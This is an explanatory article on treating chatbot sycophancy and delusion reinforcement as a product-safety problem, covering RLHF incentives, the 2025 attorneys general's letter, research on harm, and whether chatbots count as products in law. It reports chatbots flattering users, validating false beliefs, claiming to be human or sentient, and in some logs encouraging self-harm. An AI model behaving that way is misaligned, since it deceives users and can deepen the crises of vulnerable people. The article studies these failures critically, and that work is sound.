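# Regulating chatbot behaviour as a product-safety problem

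## What does it mean to treat a chatbot's behaviour as a product-safety problem?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most companies offer their chatbots as tools for work, study or looking things up. Some offer companion chatbots, such as Replika, which act as a friend, partner or confidant.

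People complain about how chatbots treat users as well as about factual errors. A chatbot may praise a poor plan, side with its user in every quarrel, or assure a user that their false belief is true. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's general tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Delusion reinforcement is a narrower and more alarming problem, in which a chatbot's replies confirm or extend a user's fixed, false beliefs. Companies influence both through behavioural design, which is the set of choices about training, instructions and features that shape how a chatbot treats its user, as distinct from its factual knowledge.

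Treating a chatbot's behaviour as a product-safety problem means asking the company that makes it to do what regulators already ask of heater manufacturers: look for dangerous faults, report them, and correct or withdraw the product. In December 2025, attorneys general (chief legal officers) from 42 US states and territories asked 13 companies to do roughly this (Attorneys General, 2025).

### How training on approval rewards agreement

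OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how it turns a raw language model into ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the system scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores are meant to reflect several things, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. When the scores come from people's choices between responses, engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores the responses.

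Ratings are the weak point. They record that somebody liked a reply, and people can like a reply because it agrees with them. If raters tend to do this, the reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that agree.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how training on these rewards changes a model's replies. In the idealised version of the method, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 20 per cent of its replies, and endorsing earns one point more than correcting. The share rises to about 40 per cent when β is 1 and about 65 per cent when β is 2. If the share starts at only 1 per cent, it rises to less than 3 per cent when β is 1, so a model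 that rarely endorses the claim to begin with has some protection. Training amplifies a bias in the rewards but does not create it. When β is small, endorsement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average. When β is large, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase it even if corrections score higher on average. Much the same happens if a company skips this training and instead has the model draft many replies, sending only the one with the highest score.

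*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people's preference for agreeable replies is weaker than usually claimed. The researchers work at Meta, one of the 13 companies, but their data are still useful. In three collections of human choices between replies, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the preference was often largest where the user deserved agreement. The preference also depended on who was choosing. When users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for another collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

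These findings suggest that a company can reduce flattery through its choice of raters and questions. They don't refute the mechanism, because even a small bias toward flattery can be amplified, and the Meta researchers did not train models on the data they audited.

Companies reward chatbots using judgements from other models as well as from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked one such judge to write marking criteria for agreeable-sounding values, without mentioning flattery. Its criteria for "social harmony" included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model under 20 such sets of criteria and found inappropriate agreement in 39.9 per cent of test replies, against 36.9 per cent under criteria favouring the opposite values. The difference is modest, and they had picked the values to bring it out.

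Something similar happened in a released product when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company withdrew the update within days.

### Persona, memory, length and claims to be human

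Besides training a chatbot, a company can shape its behaviour by giving it a persona through written instructions, or by letting users do so. Character.AI, a platform built around such personas, has hosted characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, as the Illinois Attorney General noted in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

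Giving a chatbot memory is another choice. Many chatbots keep a summary of information about a user and place it before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in every model and ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

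The same experiment bears on whether long sessions make matters worse, as many people suspect. A long preceding conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate slightly, while one full of personal detail raised it by about 2 points. So length by itself may not be the problem. But the researchers wrote the conversations in advance and graded a single reply, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person and a chatbot reinforce each other for weeks.

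Finally, a company decides whether its chatbot may claim to be a person. The attorneys general collected chatbot replies that included "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU".

### Three bodies of law and a faulty heater

Lawyers have three different ways of dealing with a dangerous product, and public discussion of chatbots tends to run them together.

Product-safety regulation is a set of public rules that make companies prevent, report and correct dangers. An authority enforces the rules and can act before anyone is injured. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does this for most household goods. In Britain, enforcement falls chiefly to the Office for Product Safety and Standards and local councils, and in the European Union to the member states' market surveillance authorities.

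Product liability is private law. An injured person sues the makers or suppliers of a defective product for compensation. The court looks back at one injury, although a large award may persuade a company to change the product for everyone.

Consumer-protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so a state can sue over a misleading promise of safety without having to prove that the product was defective. At least eight states sued OpenAI on these grounds in October 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They alleged, among other things, that the company had misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Such suits can lead to large settlements. In August 2026, Meta settled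 with nearly every state over its social media platforms for $18 billion and promised stronger child-safety measures. Unlike a regulation, however, that promise did not bind Meta's competitors.

The tools discussed here come from product-safety regulation. The example of a company that sells an electric heater whose thermostat sometimes fails to cut the power shows how they differ.

- **Defect report.** An engineer finds the fault in testing, and the company notifies the regulator that the heater may contain a dangerous fault. Nothing has burned yet.
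- **Incident disclosure.** A heater sets fire to a customer's curtains, and the company reports the event. It may not know the cause.
- **Recall.** The company tells owners to stop using the heater and offers a repair, a replacement or a refund. A recall can correct a product where it stands; the heater need not go back to the factory.

Lawyers call a fault a design defect when it comes from the product's design and so affects every unit. A heater has a design defect if its drawings specify an inadequate thermostat, but not if the thermostat in one unit fails because of a badly soldered joint. Sycophancy that comes from training resembles a design defect, since everyone who uses that version of the model gets the same tendency. Unlike the heater's fault, however, sycophancy can get worse when the model is given information about the user.

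### The letter of 9 December 2025

The attorneys general made the fullest statement of the proposal so far. They wrote to developers of general chatbots, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, and to companion-chatbot companies such as Character Technologies, Replika and Nomi AI. They cited deaths, a murder-suicide and hospitalisations for psychosis, mostly from press reports. They blamed RLHF for encouraging replies that match users' beliefs, a claim that the later Meta results only partly support. They asked the companies to commit, by 16 January 2026, to 16 changes.

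| Tool | Demands | What the companies were to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3 | Recall a chatbot if they cannot stem dangerous outputs |
| Incident disclosure | 9, 10 | Log incidents and fixes in public, publish response times and complaint figures, notify exposed users |
| Nearest thing to a defect report | 11, 12, 13 | Publish known weak areas and test results, protect staff who raise concerns |
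| Warnings | 4 | Keep a warning permanently on the screen where users type |
| Testing and audit | 2, 8 | Test before release, admit outside auditors, assess child safety |
| Behavioural design | 1, 5, 14, 15, 16 | Train human raters, curb manipulative features, adapt conversations to age, set rules for alerting parents, clinicians or police |
| Company organisation | 6, 7 | Keep revenue out of safety decisions, name responsible executives |

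The third demand most plainly treats a chatbot as a household product. The attorneys general asked for "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success", and their footnote cites the CPSC's recall checklist. But they set no threshold for a recall, so each company would decide for itself whether it had failed to stem the danger.

None of the 16 demands plainly requires a company to tell a regulator about a suspected defect. Regulators would see audits and child-safety assessments, but most of the other information would go to the public or to users. In the heater case, the company reports to the authority first, which allows someone outside the company to press for a recall.

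The attorneys general relied on state-law duties to warn of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. Those duties belong mostly to product liability and consumer protection. They were threatening to sue under these two bodies of law while borrowing remedies from a third, product-safety regulation.

Much of the attorneys general's list had appeared five weeks earlier, on 3 November, when Georgetown Law (2025) published 17 proposals by Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, all former officials of federal consumer agencies. The first was recall, with a reference to "well-documented recall procedures in other industries". The proposals also include the public incident log, the 24-hour response to high-risk outputs, the named executives and the direct notices to users, often in nearly the same words.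 The attorneys general added the on-screen warning and most of the rules on conversations with children.

The demands leave out equally important measures proposed by Nguyen, Meyer and Levine. They wanted companies to tell staff how to take safety concerns to regulators, which would have partly filled the gap. They also wanted public databases of AI failures, and published research on whether memory and long sessions make sycophancy worse. They asked what number or severity of incidents had triggered each past recall, a threshold that the third demand lacks. All three thought companies were unlikely to adopt such measures unprompted, because the measures may conflict with how the companies make money.

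### How the companies replied

OpenAI told the Epoch Times that it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). It pointed to its continuing work on recognising distress but committed to none of the 16 demands. Microsoft and Google declined to comment, and Meta and Apple did not immediately respond (Rozen, 2025, *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general*). No company appears to have published a formal response to the letter, which set a January deadline.

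The companies had no obligation to act on the letter. Joint letters of this kind have no legal force, as Gizmodo pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, but they put companies on notice and may strengthen a later lawsuit. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and Pennsylvania followed, News From The States reported. Both states had signed the letter. Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had also signed it, according to the signatories listed in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

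Character.AI's later history shows why officials want more than promises. The company voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chat features, then filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General, forty attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the restrictions.

### Do the definitions work?

The demands depend on two definitions, both in footnotes. The attorneys general define sycophancy as when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", which describes a motive that nobody can determine from a reply. The examples that follow (validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions) come almost word for word from OpenAI's account of its April update, as does the qualifier "in ways that were not intended". That qualifier suited OpenAI's accident, but it fits companion chatbots poorly because the company may well intend their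 warmth.

"Delusional output" has a worse problem, because the attorneys general define it too broadly. Their definition covers output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including anthropomorphic outputs, in which the chatbot presents itself as human. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a treaty has therefore produced a delusional output, and arguably so has one that tells a bedtime story in which a character complains of being tired.

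The recall demand covers only "dangerous" outputs, and the duties to test and to notify users cover only "potentially harmful" ones. But the ninth demand asks companies to publicise changes to their training whenever they detect sycophantic and delusional outputs, whether or not those outputs could cause harm. Taken literally, it would fill the public record with ordinary mistakes, making it harder to find serious cases, such as a conversation that preceded a hospital admission.

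Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy more tightly, counting a reply as a failure only if it does not challenge a claim that warrants correction. Their automated grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 examples. With no user profile added, the 14 models failed on between 0.2 and 48 per cent of the test messages. That spread is wide enough for an authority to tell one product from another, at least on messages written to provoke sycophancy.

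That measures agreement, but agreeing that a bad sonnet is good isn't dangerous. Delusion reinforcement is closer to what worried the attorneys general, but it depends on the user's mental state as well as the reply. To count cases of it, a company would have to judge from typed messages alone whether a user has a fixed delusion or is merely mistaken. The attorneys general's definition doesn't require that judgement, but it counts every factual error, even a wrong date.

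## How strong is the evidence that design choices cause the harm?

To show that a chatbot's design causes harm, a regulator has to establish that a design choice changes the chatbot's replies, that the replies change the user, and that the change harms the user. Showing that a thermostat can cause a fire is simpler, because an engineer can put the heater on a bench and watch it overheat. Researchers have tested each of the three steps for chatbots, but rarely together, and they have run most of their experiments on the general public rather than on the people who seem to be at greatest risk.

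### Design and replies

Some of the clearest evidence that design matters comes from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the new version followed the company's rules in 92 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. In a similar test on emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50 to 97 per cent. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion. But clinicians who compared replies at OpenAI's request also judged that the new model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o.

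A model can do well on such tests and still miss distress that emerges slowly. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, scripted two versions of a long conversation about everyday tasks in which a user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user mentions all five in a single message near the end in one version, and one at a time in the other. Three community mental health workers decided what a good response would be.

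Across more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the workers' standard 26 to 59 per cent of the time when the signs appeared together and 3 to 6 per cent when they were spread out. For two Claude models, the figures were 68 to 97 per cent and 59 to 87 per cent. Because every model received the same messages, differences between users can't explain the gap. But we can't tell from this test which training choice produced it. Someone would have to change one choice at a time, and for most of these products only the company can do that.

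In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for replies that go beyond missing a sign of distress and could make a crisis worse, such as validating harmful beliefs or steering the user away from other people. Most of the team work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They had a language model play six characters with suicidal thoughts or plans, and ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with companion apps and general chatbots. Another model graded the transcripts.

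The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0 for the general chatbots. They were also more likely to encourage harmful action once a character had described a plan. But Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, averaged 12.0, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. A rule that covered only companion apps would miss one of the worst performers. Six experts approved the grading model's definitions, which is weaker validation than having experts check its grades.

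GPT-5.5 was among the safest products when a character was openly suicidal, so a regulator that tested only open crises would have passed it. But it was also one of the four models that nearly always fell short when the signs appeared gradually.

Sycophancy towards people who are not in crisis is also common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and concluded that they affirm users' actions 49 per cent more often than people do. This figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one of the three sets of questions. For that set, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all of them posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of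 cases.

Another set contained 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time. But the typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the acts.

### What one conversation can do

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether such replies change people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the Reddit forum had found them at fault, then read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked for eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel of their own.

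| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The numbers are differences, in points on a seven-point scale, between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups. They are smaller when the quarrel is real, but still clearly nonzero. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the replies must have caused the differences.

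Making the reply warmer or colder had no significant effect on either outcome, and neither did telling participants that it came from an AI rather than a person. This weakens the case for solving the problem with a notice reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

It is harder to say how much of the effect comes from flattery. In the imagined quarrels, the comparison group read a reply telling them they were in the wrong, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of praise and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which set out several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's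 perspective less.

The two teams, which share some members, measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. But the results suggest that a chatbot which pushes back may do some good that a neutral one does not. If so, a regulator would have to decide which version is the safe one. Both teams also measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so we don't know how the chatbots affected later behaviour, such as whether people apologised the following week.

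### Several weeks of use

In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use none. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, but they became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

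*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying behavioural design as one would study a drug. The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by joking, confiding and claiming to have feelings. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of the pattern, from −1 to +1, for four weeks of short conversations every weekday.

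Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones left people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about 0.5. The median model released in 2025 behaved like a version set to 0.28, so making an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer would bring it close to that peak.

The researchers found no clear effect on mental health, loneliness or social connection, however. For mental health, they combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into one measure. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which leaves room for only a tiny average effect in either direction.

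Some participants seem to have reacted badly, which an average can hide. About 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. They estimated one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when those people also discussed emotional subjects. However, the pattern is based on participants' ratings, and nobody received a diagnosis.

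Other trials had similar results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and it was less habit-forming than the word games.

In a larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers, who included OpenAI staff, randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to talk. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. People often cite this result as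 evidence that heavy use is harmful, but somebody having a bad month may well talk for longer.

The choices that the researchers did randomise had small and mixed effects. Participants assigned to personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. No group went without a chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

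The trials also tested light use. Fang's participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. By contrast, the people in the most alarming cases sent thousands of messages.

### Delusional spirals

A flattering chatbot might strengthen a false belief. Suppose a user gives a strange theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, and assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. If the user treats every reply as fresh evidence, each agreement triples the odds, and after five the theory looks 71 per cent likely. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, those replies contain no information about whether the theory is true. Researchers have simulated how sycophancy might produce delusional beliefs. Such models show that a spiral is possible, but they don't measure how often real users reason this way.

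*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of real delusional spirals. It draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came through a support group. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half concerned a chatbot's supposed consciousness. One participant died by suicide.

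A language model labelled the messages, agreeing with the majority of human labellers about 78 per cent of the time on a sample. It labelled more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2 per cent it implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages.

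The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in danger. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent. It also encouraged some users who expressed violent thoughts, though the paper gives the share as a third in one place and 17 per cent in another.

These logs are good evidence that chatbots took part in the delusions, and in several cases reporters had independently confirmed events that the users described. They are much weaker evidence that the chatbots caused the delusions. The researchers excluded logs that contained no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so nobody can say whether sycophancy in 70 per cent of messages is unusual. The sycophancy label is also broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just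 said, which counsellors also do. The researchers note that the romantic messages found in long conversations could either promote excessive use or result from it.

Clinical reports have similar limits. Moore and colleagues cite a detailed case report of one patient's delusions involving a chatbot, and a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have contributed to harm. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more recent study of health records at a large medical centre, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61 per cent involved a first episode of psychosis.

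The last figure could mean that chatbots help to trigger psychosis in people who have never had it. It could also mean that patients having a first episode are younger and use chatbots more, or that their doctors are more likely to ask what changed. Researchers would at least need to compare the figure with the proportion of first episodes among all the centre's patients with psychosis. Case notes can also understate chatbot involvement, because the record won't mention a chatbot if the doctor never asks about one.

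Researchers remain cautious about attributing the harm to design choices. *DelusionEval* (2026), which presents a test for chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, says only that sycophancy and human-like behaviour "may also be associated with psychological harms".

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

A company can search its own conversations to count cases across an entire product, which no clinic can do. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is 700, 1,500 and 1,500 people per million weekly users, with some overlap between the groups.

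OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. One reason is that detection errors can make very different true rates look the same. If 5 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system finds 4 of them but wrongly flags 3 other users, the reported rate will be 0.07 per cent and nearly half of the flags will be false alarms. A system that made no false alarms but missed half of the true cases would report the same rate if the true rate were 0.14 per cent. Even the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

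More importantly, these figures count people who were unwell while using ChatGPT, many of whom would have been ill that week anyway, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT made unwell.

Trials may have found no severe harm partly because they were too small to detect it. If 0.07 per cent of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, we would expect to see them in only one or two of the 2,028 people in Kirk's main trial. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. So the absence of severe illness from the trials is weak evidence that chatbots don't cause it.

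Few university teams could run a trial of that size, but a large chatbot company could. It could give an updated model to some randomly chosen users a month before the rest and compare how often the two groups showed signs of crisis. OpenAI reported in its October figures that the new model behaved better, but it included no such comparison to show whether users were better off.

### Are unwell people simply using chatbots more?

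When researchers find that heavy users are lonelier or more distressed, the loneliness or distress may have led to the heavy use. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of users in severe psychological distress. Severe distress would therefore be about one and a half times as common among people who use AI for support as among AI users in general, even if no chatbot had ever harmed anyone.

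Surveying people more than once helps because it shows which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. But a bereavement or a break-up could cause the companionship use, the reduced contact and the lower well-being. The researchers also asked users to choose a single main purpose for using chatbots in the first survey but to rate several in the second, so some of the apparent change in use may come from the wording.

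The observational studies also conflict. *CoMPASS* (2026) describes several that linked AI companionship to greater loneliness on average, and to growing emotional dependence in a subgroup of users. Others found that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The studies probably attracted different kinds of people. Participants recruited from a support group for people harmed by chatbots are likely to report worse experiences than those recruited from a forum for enthusiasts.

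### Benefits

Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37 per cent had used a chatbot to support their mental health or well-being. Of those, 66 per cent found it beneficial and 20 per cent said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11 per cent said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9 per cent said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Users were judging for themselves what the chatbot had caused, so their reports of benefit and harm need the same caution.

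There is some firmer evidence of benefit. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list did. A waiting list is a fairly weak comparison. The chatbot was also intended for treatment, so the result doesn't carry over to a general chatbot that happens to respond supportively. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional subjects for a month ended up with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

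Some people value the behaviour that regulators want to reduce. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines six months of posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating, and some feared it was addictive. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and said it helped. The same users described isolated and mentally ill people as the most likely to become dependent on it. A change that protects some of these people could take comfort away from others, and no trial has yet measured the net effect.

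### Where the chain holds

A regulator could already prove that a company's choices affect how its chatbot treats people, that sycophantic replies make people more sure of themselves in a quarrel, and that a warmer chatbot makes people more attached to it. It would be harder to prove that these effects on people are harmful. The effects are modest, and the trials found little or no damage to mental health on average. Whether feeling sad at the end of a chat counts as an injury is also partly a legal question.

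In cases of delusion and suicide, the harm is clear but its cause is uncertain. The chat logs make it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, and I would be surprised if the chatbot contributed in none of the 19 cases.

No study has yet estimated how many of those people would have become just as ill without a chatbot, or how many fewer would become ill if the chatbot were less agreeable. The evidence is therefore weaker for more severe effects, and weakest for the ones that prompted the attorneys general to write.

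## Is a chatbot a product in law?

A safety regulator can order a chatbot's recall only if the law that gives it that power covers chatbots, even when the evidence of harm is conclusive. These laws define "product" differently, and under some of them a chatbot's status depends on whether it comes with a physical object.

Suppose a toy maker uses a company's language model as the voice of a stuffed panda, and the company also lets anyone talk to the model on a web page. The panda is an ordinary toy with a battery and a speaker, so it counts as a product everywhere. The web version is harder to classify.

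| Law | Main use | Deciding words | Is the browser version a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Defect reports, recalls | "any article" | Probably not |
| US case law | Compensation | "geared to the tangible world" | Unsettled |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Incident reports, recalls | "any item" | Disputed |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Compensation | "software" | Yes, if marketed after 9 December 2026 |
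| UK Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 | New safety rules | "tangible item" | No |
| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Compensation | "any goods or electricity" | Probably not |

The EU has extended compensation law to software more clearly than it has extended its regulators' powers, and current proposals in the UK and US would do the same. Someone hurt by the browser version of a chatbot might therefore be able to sue in a country where no product-safety authority could recall it.

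### The word "article"

The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defined a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof", that a company makes or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use. Personal use is enough, so a free chatbot is not exempt merely because nobody buys it. The obstacle to treating a chatbot as a consumer product is the word "article", which Congress did not define.

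In ordinary English an article is an object, and one federal appeals court has read the word that way in a different statute. ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission (2015) concerned digital models of teeth sent to the United States over the internet. The commission could block imported "articles", but two of the three judges held that the word meant "material things" and did not include data. The decision doesn't determine what the word means in the safety statute, but a chatbot company would cite it.

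The case for including software is weaker. Congress didn't list software among the things it excluded from the definition, such as tobacco, aircraft and food, but that omission proves little, because nobody in 1972 needed to exclude chatbots and an exclusion matters only for things the definition would otherwise cover. A better argument starts from the law's purpose. Congress found that complex products often left users unable "to anticipate risks and to safeguard themselves adequately", and this fairly describes someone several weeks into a delusional conversation with a chatbot. But a court would begin with the word "article" in the definition. Since 2024, US courts have also interpreted such statutes for themselves rather than deferring to the agency, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission couldn't settle the matter by announcing a wider reading.

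CPSC staff wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), a report that the commissioners neither reviewed nor adopted. The staff found no statute that let the agency regulate AI applications specifically, but concluded that it had authority over consumer products "with AI/ML integrated into them". They proposed to screen products for AI components, determine what those components do, analyse how they affect consumers, and check whether a product that learns remains safe as it changes.

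This procedure involves starting with a product and looking for the AI inside it. It works for the panda, but with the browser version, the only physical product is the user's own laptop or phone, and recalling that would make no sense.

### What the Commission will do about toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 safety report, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave testers a "detailed 10-point list" of places to find knives in a house and explained how to light a match. The Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny both gave sexually explicit answers, and their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

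Senators who wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2026 had found more than 2,000 results for "AI toys" on Amazon. They noted in their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that such toys are built on general language models, although OpenAI advises that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

Two months earlier, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey had written to the CPSC. The original letter, on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), is mistakenly dated 15 January 2025 instead of 2026. The senators asked what the Commission had done to make AI toys safe for young children, how many of the toys were in circulation, what independent testing they undergo before sale, and whether the Commission needed more authority from Congress.

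The Commission replied on 13 February. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, published by Conventus Law, the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, described the agency as neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. He wrote that taking on such harms would be a novel expansion of its mandate.

Three days later, Peter A. Feldman, Acting Chairman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), told a toy industry audience that the CPSC was "not a content regulator" (Feldman, 2026). He also excluded from the agency's remit physical injuries "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation".

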